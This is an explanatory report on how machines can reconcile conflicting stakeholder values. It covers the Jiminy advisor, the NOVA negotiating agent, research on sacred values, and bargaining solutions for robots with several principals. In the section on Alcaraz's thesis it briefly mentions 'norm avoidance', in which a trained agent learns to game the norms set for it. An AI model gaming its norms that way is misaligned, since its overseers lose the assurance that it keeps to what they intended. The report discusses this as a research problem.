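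"The Jiminy Advisor" compares the stakeholders to countries in international law, which have no ranking among them but still need to settle cross-border disputes over contracts and inheritance. It also points out that each country's legal code has its own rules for such disputes, whereas Jiminy has one set of precedence rules for everybody. Whoever writes those rules, possibly the manufacturer, can therefore decide the hardest cases.

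Liao and colleagues try to stop stakeholders from exploiting these rules. Suppose the law takes precedence in life-threatening situations, and the law's own rules classify a situation as life-threatening. If another stakeholder's classification defeats this one, the law's precedence can't restore it. But the safeguard is incomplete. If the two classifications merely contradict each other, so that each defeats the other, both positions pass the test, including the one in which the law gains precedence from its own classification.

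Someone also needs the authority to set the list of conflicts that the stakeholders supposedly share, because a single entry can change the outcome. In the speaker example, the law's argument defeats the household's argument for privacy only because the list treats legal compliance and privacy as incompatible. If the list treated them as compatible, the argument for collecting data would still fail under the same precedence rules, but nothing would defeat the argument for privacy, which would defeat the argument for reporting. The speaker would then protect its users' privacy and not tell the authorities about the grave threat.

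Liao and colleagues defend the design partly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Any single stakeholder left in charge, they argue, would write rules that favour itself, and they don't want a majority vote to settle what is moral. They also accept that the stakeholders can't be available whenever the machine faces a decision.

One objection is that if people must foresee the situations anyway, they could settle the conflicts before deployment and do without Jiminy. Liao, Pardo and colleagues reply in an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor* that stakeholders change during a machine's life. Keeping their rules separate shows who supported which decision and lets the operator add or remove a stakeholder without starting again. This is a good reason not to merge the rules into one rulebook, but it doesn't answer the complaint about consent, since a new tenant's rules would enter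 a system whose precedence rules somebody else had already chosen.

The result also may not last. A conflict removed in the first step can return in the second, as it did for the speaker, so stopping early can miss a disagreement that follows from the stakeholders' own rules. Liao and colleagues also consider letting users switch Jiminy off so that it no longer constrains the machine. A household that kept losing on privacy would have a reason to do this, while the law and the manufacturer would have no equivalent option.

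### Speed and explanations

Jiminy doesn't need to consult anyone, so it can in principle advise a machine that has no time to wait for people, such as a self-driving car. But the computation may be slow, because the number of candidate positions grows exponentially from one stage to the next. Liao and colleagues suggest that time-critical systems start with the separate views and go as far as the deadline allows, but they give no running times. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis supervised by van der Torre, Alcaraz (2026) describes Jiminy's reasoning as computationally demanding and adds that Jiminy has no way to handle uncertainty about an action's outcome.

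The stronger advantage is that Jiminy can explain its decisions. If the household asks why the speaker didn't protect its privacy, the answer is that the argument for complying with the law defeated the argument for privacy, and a precedence rule for grave threats stopped the privacy argument from attacking it in return. The household can then dispute the classification of the threat, the precedence rule or the supposed conflict between privacy and the law. An average of everyone's weights would give it much less to dispute. But Jiminy can't explain the precedence rule itself, because the system contains no reason for it.

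Explanations also require openness. In the 2023 design, the stakeholders' rules are public so that others can scrutinise them. Alcaraz points out that stored rules may reveal sensitive information about a stakeholder, and that having to make everything explicit may discourage people from disclosing their arguments. Jiminy can't use an argument that a stakeholder withholds. It also gives no advice when a situation matches none of the rules, and the machine then follows its ordinary program.

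### The dialogue version

Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, themselves members of the Luxembourg group, criticise the design in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning* for giving stakeholders "no control" over how Jiminy uses their norms. They propose a Dialogue Jiminy, in which each stakeholder has an avatar, a program that argues on its behalf. An avatar could make a claim, ask why another avatar holds one, give reasons, concede a point or retract a claim. Language models would turn people's informal wishes into formal rules and translate the outcome back into plain language. The explanation would show which avatars had convinced which opponents.

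This would give stakeholders more influence over how their rules become arguments, but programs would still do the conceding. The avatars would also choose their own strategies, so the outcome could depend on which program argues best. Black and Atkinson's two agents missed an available agreement just because one opened with the wrong argument.

The dialogue version is still at an early stage and is the subject of *A DJ for Machine Ethics*, a University of Luxembourg project funded from 2025 to 2028. The work plan on the university's *Organization* page includes a dialogue protocol, the language interface, demonstrators of both versions, and case studies on autonomous cars and food recommendations. In April 2026 the project's *Publications* page listed only the 2023 article, which predates the project and describes the version without dialogue.

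Alcaraz's thesis extends the original design in a different direction, using an adapted Jiminy to train a software agent by trial and error. The agent learns from Jiminy's verdicts on whether its actions broke a norm. Alcaraz tested this in a simulated taxi environment, with norms such as a ban on speeding. The thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts the exceptions to a norm from data on past behaviour, which saves work but moves the stakeholders even further from the arguments made in their name. It also identifies a problem Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*, in which an agent learns to game the norms, so a machine trained this way might not keep to what the stakeholders meant even if they agreed on a rule and its exceptions.

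None of these publications reports a test of either version with people. The 2023 article supports its design with proofs and worked examples. According to its extended abstract, the shortcomings of such methods are hard to evaluate at this point, beyond the obvious engineering difficulties. Pardo and colleagues describe a planned platform for user experiments, which would connect a logic engine to a chatbot. In a simple first experiment, researchers could show a household the rules it supplied and the decision Jiminy reached, and ask whether it accepts the result.

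## Negotiating over rules: the NOVA agent, and values people refuse to trade

Jiminy works only with the rules that its stakeholders supplied, so nobody can suggest a milder version of a rule when a conflict arises. In a negotiation, the household could have let the smart speaker collect data without permission on condition that the manufacturer deleted the recordings once the threat had passed. NOVA ("Norms and Values") is a software agent that makes such counteroffers. It follows a negotiation *protocol*, which sets which moves each party may make and when the talks end.

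### Alternating offers and step-by-step concession

Under *alternating offers*, one party makes a proposal, and the next can accept it, make a counteroffer or walk away. The parties take turns until everyone accepts the same proposal, somebody leaves, or a shared deadline passes. The deadline guarantees that the talks end, but they can end without a deal. Two parties who keep repeating their favourite proposals will run out of time, even if both would prefer a compromise to no deal.

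The *monotonic concession protocol* puts more pressure on agents to concede. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin set it out for two software agents, and *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) extends it to larger groups. In each round, both parties make a proposal at the same time. After the first round, each must either concede, by proposing something the other prefers to its previous offer, or repeat that offer. They reach a deal when one party likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own. If neither concedes in the same round, the talks fail.

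Suppose a hospital and a government agency are negotiating over access to patients' records. They consider four rules and score each one, with 0 for having no deal. (The scores are invented.)

| Who may read the records | Hospital | Agency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, if the patient consents | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| One officer, with a warrant | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| One officer, for a national security case | 4 | 8 | 32 |
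| The whole agency, at any time | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The protocol doesn't determine who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested comparing what each party would lose by accepting the other's proposal, as a share of what it would lose if the talks failed. The party with the smaller share has less reason to risk failure, so it concedes.

The hospital opens with the first rule and the agency with the last. The hospital would lose 8 of its 9 points (0.89) by accepting the agency's proposal, and the agency would lose 8 of its 10 (0.80) by accepting the hospital's. The agency would lose the smaller share, so it concedes and proposes access for national security cases. Now the hospital would lose 5 of 9 (0.56) and the agency 6 of 8 (0.75), so the hospital concedes and proposes access with a warrant. The hospital would then lose 3 of 7 (0.43) and the agency 3 of 8 (0.38), so the agency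 accepts the warrant. Zeuthen's method leads to the deal with the highest product of the two scores, which is one way to define a fair deal.

With two parties and a finite list of possible deals, the protocol always ends, because nobody can take back a concession. The parties can't get stuck, since each can always concede by adopting the other's proposal. They reach a deal as long as at least one of them concedes in every round. Zeuthen's method ensures this, but each party needs to know the other's scores to apply it, which gives both a reason to bluff. The method can also fail at the last step if both shares are equal. Both parties are then supposed to concede, but either could do better by refusing while the other concedes, and if both refuse, they reach no deal.

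### What counts as a concession to a group

With more than two parties, a proposal can be better for one of the other parties and worse for another. Endriss compares seven definitions of a concession. In the table, "stuck" means the parties haven't agreed and none of them can make a move that counts as a concession.

| A concession must | Do the talks always end? | Can they get stuck? | Can the other parties check it? |
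|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit every other party (strong) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit at least one other party (weak) | No | No | If they talk to each other |
| Benefit at least one and harm none (Pareto) | Yes | Yes | If they talk to each other |
| Raise the others' total score (utilitarian) | Yes | No | No |
| Raise the lowest score among the others (egalitarian) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raise the product of the others' scores (Nash) | Yes | Only if some deals are worth 0 to someone | No |
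| Be worse for the party making it (egocentric) | Yes | No | No |

The 2006 paper included an example in which Pareto concessions get stuck. Endriss, in *Errata*, later withdrew the example as wrong and called the question open. Four parties are enough to show that they can get stuck:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Proposal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Party 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
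| Party 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Party 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Each party proposes its own favourite. If party 1 switches to proposal 2 or 3, party 4 is worse off, and if it switches to proposal 4, party 3 is worse off. The other parties face the same problem, so nobody can make a Pareto concession. The talks fail even though all four would prefer any of these proposals to no deal. The utilitarian definition would let them continue, because any switch by party 1 raises the others' total from 6 to at least 7. But the others can only confirm this by revealing their scores to each other, and they may lie about them.

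So no single one of the seven definitions guarantees that the talks end, keeps them from getting stuck, and also lets the other parties check each concession. Alternating offers avoid the problem by letting people propose anything and relying on the deadline to end the talks.

### How NOVA revises a rule

In *Nova*, Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021) use alternating offers to negotiate norms. They represent each norm by its type (a commitment, a prohibition or an authorisation), who it applies to, who that party answers to, the condition that triggers it, and what it requires, forbids or allows. For example, a hospital may authorise a government officer to read a patient's records if the officer presents a case. An authorisation in this sense also binds the party that grants it, so the hospital breaks the norm if the officer presents a case and can't get the records.

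NOVA also needs a description of the domain. Part of it is public, such as the fact that a government officer belongs to the government agency. The rest is private to each agent and describes how actions and conditions affect that agent's values. For example, written consent may be better for privacy than verbal consent but worse for a patient's safety in an emergency.

When NOVA receives an offer, it looks for improvements by changing who the norm applies to, its condition, the action or the type of norm. It scores each change by adding the weights of the values it promotes and subtracting the weights of those it harms. If the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3, restricting access from the whole agency to one officer scores 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If the agency's weights are the reverse, the same change scores −0.4 for the agency, so accepting it would be a concession.

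NOVA keeps the changes with positive scores and applies further changes to the results, which produces a network of possible counteroffers. It starts with offers that are many improvements away from the other side's first proposal, and moves to offers with fewer improvements as the deadline approaches. (The formula printed in the article reverses this order, unless its "current time" means the time remaining.) If several offers are equally good, NOVA chooses the one most similar to the other side's latest offer. It accepts an offer that scores at least as high as the one it was about to make.

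Aydoğan and colleagues give an example inspired by Apple's dispute with the FBI. In it, a government agency puts national security first and a hospital puts patient privacy first.

1. The agency proposes that anyone in the agency may read patients' records, without conditions.
2. The hospital changes the authorisation into a prohibition.
3. The agency changes it back, but limits access to cases of national security.
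4. The hospital keeps the condition and replaces the whole agency with a government officer.

If the agency accepts, an officer may read a patient's records in a national security case. The agency would get access when security is most at stake, and the hospital would protect privacy the rest of the time. Neither side proposed this rule at the start, and neither has changed its ranking of privacy and security.

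### The experiment with people

Aydoğan and colleagues tested NOVA on 16 computer science students. The students played the government agency and had five minutes to negotiate over a single norm with software that played the hospital. Each student faced NOVA first and then a simpler baseline agent. The baseline also started with the offer best for its own side, but it conceded one step per turn regardless of the time left.

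Seven students had instructions to secure unconditional access to the records. The other nine could settle for access by one officer who presented a national security case. The table gives the averages. An asterisk marks a difference between NOVA and the baseline that was significant at the 5% level.

| | Unconditional access: NOVA | Unconditional access: baseline | Conditional access: NOVA | Conditional access: baseline |
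|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the deal for both sides (0–1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Number of rounds | 8.71 | 11 | 8.56 | 9.78 |
| Student's rating of the deal (0–10) | 6.43 | 3.71 | 7.78* | 4.56 |
| Opponent was collaborative (1–7) | 4.50 | 3.21 | 4.78* | 3.33 |
| Opponent's approach made sense (1–7) | 4.86 | 4.71 | 4.78* | 4.00 |

NOVA's average was better on every measure, but only three of the ten differences were significant, and all three were ratings by students who had room to compromise. The differences in deal quality were not quite significant (p = 0.08 and 0.09), and the differences in speed had higher p-values.

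NOVA may have produced more deals, rather than the "better agreements" described in the article's abstract. Three students in each group failed to reach a deal with the baseline. If these failures counted as 0, the deals that the others made with the baseline averaged about 0.5, the same as NOVA's. The records of the talks also support this explanation. Students facing the baseline often spent 10 to 15 rounds swapping authorisations for prohibitions, then ended with a prohibition or nothing, while most talks with NOVA ended in an authorisation.

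The order of the talks is a more serious weakness. The instructions told every student to negotiate with NOVA first, so the students may have been more tired, or harder to please, when they negotiated with the baseline. The measure of transparency was also weak. Students answered whether their opponent had negotiated in a way that made sense, and they could say yes without knowing which values the software was protecting.

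The main limitation for agreeing on values is that the students had no personal stake. Their instructions specified what to prefer and what to settle for, so they could give up a point as they would in a game. People may behave differently when the values are their own.

### Values people refuse to trade

NOVA's arithmetic is based on the assumption that a large enough gain for one value can make up for a loss to another. The position paper *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* proposes that software agents negotiate norms among themselves, with a human designer deciding what each value means to each agent. It makes a related assumption, that the agents can grade how well a norm serves a value on a continuous scale from complete neglect to perfect compliance.

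Psychologists call a value *sacred* if a person refuses to exchange it for material benefits, however large. *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) studied such values by surveying 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Respondents reacted to hypothetical peace deals in which their own side gave something up. For the settlers this was land, for the refugees the right to return to homes in what is now Israel, and for the students sovereignty over Jerusalem.

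The deals came in three versions. In the basic version, which the researchers called "taboo", one side would make the compromise in exchange for peace. A "taboo+" deal added a material incentive, such as money. In a "tragic" deal, the other side also made a symbolic concession over something it held sacred.

Among respondents who regarded the issue as sacred, the added incentive increased anger and support for violent opposition, while the symbolic concession reduced both. Respondents who were willing in principle to compromise didn't show this pattern. Fewer than half of the settlers regarded the issue as sacred, so people on the same side of a conflict can disagree about whether an issue is open to trade.

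This result contradicts the concession protocols' assumption that a party concedes by adding money to an offer that otherwise stays the same. For these respondents, the money made the offer worse, probably because it implied that their claim had a price, whereas a symbolic concession acknowledged that both sides were giving up something that could not be priced. A negotiating agent that responded to every refusal by offering more money would push such people further from a deal.

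The guarantee that two parties can always find a concession doesn't help here either. Endriss excludes from the negotiation any deal that is worse for somebody than no deal. If a sacred value rules out every deal the other side would accept, no deal is left for the protocol to find.

The surveys measured feelings and stated attitudes toward imaginary deals, and people might act differently if a government signed a real one. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) found a similar backlash in *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program*. A small but politically significant share of Iranians treated nuclear energy as sacred, and offers of economic rewards made them angrier and more opposed to a deal. The effect did not extend to nuclear weapons. Several researchers worked on both projects, so the Iranian study isn't fully independent support. Both projects also studied national conflicts,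 which people feel much more strongly about than most decisions by a home assistant.

Laboratory studies show that milder value conflicts are also harder to negotiate than conflicts of interest. Harinck, De Dreu and Van Vianen (2000), in *The Impact of Conflict Issues on Fixed-Pie Perceptions, Problem Solving, and Integrative Outcomes in Negotiation*, compared talks about interests with talks about what is right. People negotiating over interests were more likely at first to think that one side's gain had to be the other's loss. But they reached better joint results because they were more willing to give way on issues that mattered less to them in return for ones that mattered more. In *The Implications of Value Conflict*, Kouzakova, Ellemers and colleagues (2012) found that people felt more personally involved in disagreements over values than in those over interests, and saw less common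 ground with the other side.

These findings suggest that presenting a question as a conflict of values makes compromise harder, though not necessarily impossible, so a mediator might do better to ask what each party needs the rule to do.

### Which disagreements concession can settle

Concession works best when a rule has parts the parties can adjust separately. The hospital and the agency could change who reads the records and under what conditions, without deciding whether privacy matters more than security in general. The couple could also negotiate a rule for cases like the secret cigarette, where their home assistant seems to face a yes-or-no choice. They might agree that the assistant keeps one person's secrets unless the other's health is at risk.

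The parties must also be willing to give up some of one value for more of another. A mediator could ask each person whether any benefit would make a particular compromise acceptable. Someone who says no may be bluffing to get better terms, but if the answer is sincere, offering more money or convenience is likely to backfire. It would be safer to treat the demand as a fixed limit and negotiate over everything else, as the drone designers in Autili and colleagues' example do with aviation law. An acknowledgement from the other side might also help, although the evidence for this comes from people judging imaginary peace deals.

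Fixed limits fail when they contradict each other. Suppose one member of a household insists that the assistant never record conversations, and another insists that it always record them in case of an accident. No rule for the shared living room can satisfy both. One of them must give up an absolute demand, or the household needs another way to decide, such as a vote.

Negotiation is also a poor way to settle a factual question. If the agency thinks unrestricted access would prevent attacks and the hospital doubts it, a compromise won't show who is right. They should look at the evidence first, then negotiate over whatever they still disagree about.

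### Agreed rules and changing values

A rule that everyone accepts may not suit them for long. Aydoğan and colleagues see the stability of an agent's values as an advantage of their method, because the same agent can represent someone in repeated negotiations. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) take a different view in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*. Munindar Singh co-authored both papers.

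The 2026 paper describes a system as in *value-norm equilibrium* when its norms align with its members' values, so that people can follow the rules while acting on their values. This differs from equilibrium in game theory, where no party gains by changing its own strategy. A member who dislikes a rule but fears the punishment for breaking it might have nothing to gain by disobeying, but the rule would still conflict with that person's values.

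Ajmeri and colleagues argue that value-norm equilibrium is not permanent. Members join and leave, people's priorities change, and new technology or laws can make a norm obsolete. One of their examples is a vaccination requirement that stays in force after a pandemic ends. People may also discover what they value only when they have to act on it, so some disagreements will emerge after the group has settled its rules.

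Compliance alone doesn't show whether a rule still fits. Most passengers may ignore a strict mask rule, while someone who gets vaccinated despite religious objections still counts as a success in the compliance figures. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore propose also tracking complaints, emotional reactions to enforcement and repeated violations. If one officer reads a hospital record without a case, it might be an isolated lapse, but if many officers do so, the hospital and the agency should reconsider the rule.

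When values and norms no longer match, the organisation can revise the norms or members can reconsider their values. People lose trust in norms that are revised too slowly and struggle to coordinate when norms change too quickly. If members never reconsider their values, the organisation may have to keep adjusting its rules to passing demands. But asking members to reconsider is risky, because a system could restore alignment by persuading them to want what the rules already require. Ajmeri and colleagues want agents to consult the people they represent when necessary and to preserve their autonomy.

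Their paper is a research agenda, with no experiment or data on how quickly negotiated norms drift. It doesn't specify how much misalignment should trigger a revision, and calls this an open problem.

Reopening a negotiation also changes the parties' bargaining positions. When the hospital and the agency first negotiated, they would have had no rule if they failed to agree. If their agreement stays in force until both accept a replacement, the side it favours can now keep it by refusing any change. They could avoid this by giving the rule an expiry date, but each would then have to negotiate again without knowing whether it would get terms as good.

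## Several people sharing one machine: bargaining solutions

The protocols in the previous section reach a deal offer by offer. Bargaining solutions, which come from bargaining theory in economics and game theory, pick a deal directly, using only the set of possible deals and each party's *fallback*, meaning what that party gets at the disagreement point.

Suppose two housemates, Ruth and Tom, are thinking of buying a home robot together. They would be its *principals*, the people on whose behalf it acts. They have to agree on one *policy*, a complete set of instructions for what it does in each situation. The possible policies run from entirely Tom's way (x = 0) to entirely Ruth's way (x = 1). Ruth scores a policy at x, and Tom scores it at 1 − x². Tom barely minds the early concessions, since moving from 0 to 0.1 lowers his score by only 0.01, but moving from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by 0.19.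 If they can't agree, they don't buy the robot and both score 0.

### Nash's solution and its main rival

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed four conditions that a reasonable deal should meet. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe them as conditions on bargaining in good faith:

- *Scale invariance:* if one party rescales their scores, for instance by marking out of 100 instead of 10, the deal stays the same.
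- *Pareto efficiency:* no other deal is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- *Symmetry:* if the parties are in identical positions, they do equally well.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* removing a deal that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

Only one rule meets all four, provided that the parties can agree to choose between deals by lottery. The parties work out how much each gains over their fallback, multiply the two gains, and choose the deal with the highest product. In symbols, they maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), where u is a party's score for the deal and d is their score for the fallback. When the total gain is the same, this rule favours an even split. Gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12.

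The fourth condition is open to dispute, because a party might reasonably expect more when the best deal they could hope for improves. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution without it. Each party's maximum is the most they could gain from any deal the other would still accept. The solution gives both parties the same fraction of their own maximum, and that fraction is as large as possible.

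Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution avoids an odd feature of Nash's. Suppose that in another negotiation Ruth and Tom can choose between deals worth 0 to her and 1 to him, 0.75 to each, or 1 to her and 0 to him. Both solutions pick the middle deal. Then a new deal becomes available, worth 1 to Ruth and 0.7 to Tom. For any score Ruth might get, the most Tom can get is now at least as high as before. But the new deal has the highest product of scores, so Nash's solution picks it and Tom drops from 0.75 to 0.7. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, Ruth and Tom both rise to 0.77, through a lottery between the new deal and Tom's favourite.

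### The robot, with and without a good alternative

The simplest rule is to maximise the sum of the scores. For the robot, the sum is x + 1 − x², which is highest at x = 0.5. Nash's product is x(1 − x²), which is highest where 3x² = 1, so x ≈ 0.577. Ruth and Tom could each gain at most 1, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives them equal scores, with x = 1 − x² and therefore x ≈ 0.618.

Now suppose Tom could rent his own robot, an option he rates at 0.5. Ruth's fallback is still 0. Nash's product becomes x(0.5 − x²), which is highest at x = 0.408.

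| | Ruth, if both fallbacks are 0 | Tom, if both fallbacks are 0 | Ruth, if Tom's fallback is 0.5 | Tom, if Tom's fallback is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.408 | 0.833 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.437 | 0.809 |

Only the highest sum is unaffected by Tom's alternative, but its weakness is that it depends on the scale of each person's scores. If Ruth doubles all her scores, the sum becomes 2x + 1 − x², which is highest at x = 1, so the robot does everything her way. The other two solutions would still choose the same policies.

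Removing deals that nobody would choose can change Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. Suppose both fallbacks are 0 and a safety regulation bans any policy with x above 0.8. Their original solution, 0.618, is still legal, but the ban lowers Ruth's maximum, so the solution moves to 0.554. Nash's solution stays at 0.577.

### Is it fair for fallbacks to count?

Under both bargaining solutions, the robot's policy depends on the principals' fallbacks as well as their values. Tom's rental option helps him just as being able to drive alone would have helped friend 1 in the car-sharing example. This is morally uncomfortable because if Tom can afford to rent a robot and Ruth can't, his money buys him more control over a machine they both live with. People who depend most on a shared system, such as patients with only one hospital nearby, would have the least influence over it.

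One reply is that a shared system won't exist unless people with good alternatives want it. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, argues that it doesn't matter whose values a jointly owned system ought to serve if the parties would rather have separate systems. A couple could end up with two robots working against each other, and two nations could end up in an arms race with less time to make each system safe. A policy that ignored Tom's alternative might leave Ruth with no robot.

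This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify everything that Tom gains. His option to rent justifies giving him at least 0.5, and the original Nash policy already gave him 0.667. The rise to 0.833 comes from the fact that he would lose less than Ruth by walking away. That may be a good prediction of how two hard bargainers would end up, but it is a poor argument that Ruth owes him the difference.

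Housemates who want fair terms could agree to use fallbacks only as minimums, or to bargain as if they had equal ones. They also have a practical reason to do so, since parties may exaggerate their fallbacks to win concessions, as Critch points out. If Tom has no rental option but Ruth believes he does, the bluff raises his score from 0.667 to 0.833.

### Principals who expect different things

Ruth and Tom agree about what each policy would lead to. Principals often disagree about this, and Critch shows that their disagreement changes the form an efficient policy takes.

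If the principals share the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that every Pareto efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their scores, with weights that never change. Nash's solution can be seen as a way of choosing the weights. With both fallbacks at 0, the robot's policy maximises a sum in which Ruth's weight is 0.54 and Tom's is 0.46. Tom's rental option lowers Ruth's weight to 0.45.

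In Critch's example with different beliefs, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The robot's camera will show the cake with either a red or a green tint. Alice thinks red is 90% likely, and Bob thinks green is 90% likely. They could tell the robot to split the cake, which is worth 20 to each, or to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the second instruction, so both prefer it.

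No fixed weights can produce that policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Above two thirds, she always gets all of it, and below one third, Bob does. To carry out the policy they both prefer, the robot has to change the weights after it sees the cake.

Critch proves that every Pareto efficient policy works this way. The robot multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal's beliefs assigned to what the robot has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each and the cake looks red:

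1. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
2. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.
3. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

So Alice gets the cake. If the two of them had disagreed just as strongly about a second, unrelated event and Alice had been right again, the weights would be about 0.99 and 0.01. The robot also has to use each principal's own beliefs to work out how well an action would serve that principal.

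This amounts to a bet. As long as the principals disagree about what the robot will observe, they can both expect to gain by staking some influence on it, so a policy that leaves out a bet they would both take is inefficient. But they cannot both be right to expect a gain, because Alice does better on average than with half a cake only if the true chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third.

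Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, one of them may know something the other doesn't. If Bob learned that Alice had tested the camera, he would probably revise his forecast instead of betting against her. If they came to hold the same beliefs, the weights would stop changing.

A more serious problem for a group trying to agree on values is that good forecasting increases a principal's weight on everything it cares about, even though good forecasting is not evidence of good values. A manufacturer among the principals would probably predict its own sensors' readings better than the household could. It would then gain influence over how the robot treats the household's privacy, on which it has no special insight.

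### Whether the losing party will keep to the deal

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, named this approach and built a small simulation of it. (*Reinforcement learning* trains software by reward.) A software agent crosses a grid representing a frozen lake on behalf of two principals. One wants it to reach goal 1 and believes its moves always succeed. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes one move in five sends it the wrong way.

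In one run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The principal who expected slips had thought that eight successes in a row had a probability of only about 0.17, so the other principal's relative weight had grown roughly sixfold. In another run, the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. The principal who thought this was impossible immediately lost all influence and could not regain it, because multiplying zero by any later forecast still gives zero.

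Desai and colleagues also calculated how much reward the losing principal still expected at each step, by simulating the rest of the journey 100 times under that principal's beliefs. In the run without slips, the loser's expected reward stayed high until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply. On the slippery ice, it collapsed after the first move. Desai and colleagues raise the possibility that a principal in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. The simulation shows when that temptation would arise, but its principals had no way to leave.

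In the cake example, Bob gets nothing by keeping his word once the cake looks red. If he could switch the robot off and insist on half, he would, and Alice would do the same if the cake looked green. Each would then get half a cake whatever its colour, so the bet would be worth nothing to either of them. Each can expect the extra 7 points only if neither can back out.

The policy is therefore Pareto efficient when they sign it, but someone may later have reason to leave. A contract or a technical lock could hold Bob to it. Alternatively, they could limit how much anyone can lose. If the robot tossed a coin and split the cake on heads whatever its colour, each would expect 23.5 at the start instead of 27, and whoever lost on the colour would still expect 10 before the toss. Giving up some expected gain to limit losses seems sensible for a household robot that will run for years, since a member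 whose weight has fallen almost to zero has little reason to keep accepting what the robot does.

### Bargaining between moral theories

The same mathematics can apply to one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a bargain. Each option gets a score under each theory, and the person's *credence* in a theory (how likely they think it is to be true) determines its influence. Each theory's gain is raised to the power of that credence, and the results are then multiplied as in Nash's solution.

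The best-known rival is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which means multiplying each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adding the results and choosing the option with the highest total. This requires a common unit for theories that may have nothing in common, such as one based on rights and one based on happiness. Nash's solution doesn't need a common unit, which also makes it attractive for people with very different value systems. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find several problems with it, and most of them matter for groups too.

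Theories have no natural fallback, because there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three possible fallbacks: the worst available score for each theory, a lottery in which the chance of each theory's top option equals the credence in that theory, and doing nothing. Nash's solution is usually less prone than its rival to *fanaticism*, in which a very improbable theory determines the decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. The choice of fallback can change this. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory on which the fallback is catastrophic, and 1% in a theory on which it is no worse than the first theory's top option. If the catastrophe is bad enough, Nash's solution selects the 1% theory's top option, because avoiding the fallback matters so much on the 99% theory.

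Another difficulty is that the answer depends on whether the parties bargain over decisions separately or together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between a form of utilitarianism, under which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, under which the killing does.

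| | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | +10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | +9 | +9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | +10 |

If she takes the decisions separately, Nash's solution has her toss a coin for each, which gives both theories an expected score of 0. If she takes them together, she follows each theory on the decision where that theory says more is at stake, and both score 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this dependence on grouping as a defect, because nobody can consider every decision of their life at once and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. It also gives people who share a machine a reason to bargain over several issues together, since a household that negotiates privacy, noise and safety one at a time may miss trades that would benefit everyone.

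Nash's solution also treats lotteries in a way that many people would reject. Someone torn between a poverty charity and an animal charity may want to split their money. If each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its charity gets, the solution ranks splitting the budget equally with tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which charity gets all of it. Most people who want to split their money would be less happy with the coin.

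The 2019 draft tentatively concludes that at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining. The published version is more favourable to bargaining and calls the choice between the two an open question.

Kaczmarek and colleagues later proposed a more principled fallback. They imagine that each theory owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it, and can spend that share freely if there is no deal. In their example, Jane splits her credence equally between a theory that favours creating more people and a theory that opposes it. Without a deal, one theory would spend its half of her savings on fertility treatment and the other would spend its half on contraception. The effects would cancel out, so the outcome would score 0 on both theories. Spending everything on malaria nets scores 3 on both, so they agree to that.

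Ruth and Tom could do something similar by making half of the robot's working hours each person's fallback. Their terms would then depend on an equal entitlement instead of on who can afford to rent. Tom could still leave if the result was worse for him than renting. An equal split of hours also wouldn't help with rules that apply to the whole house, such as whether the robot records conversations.

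### Different ideas of a fair bargain

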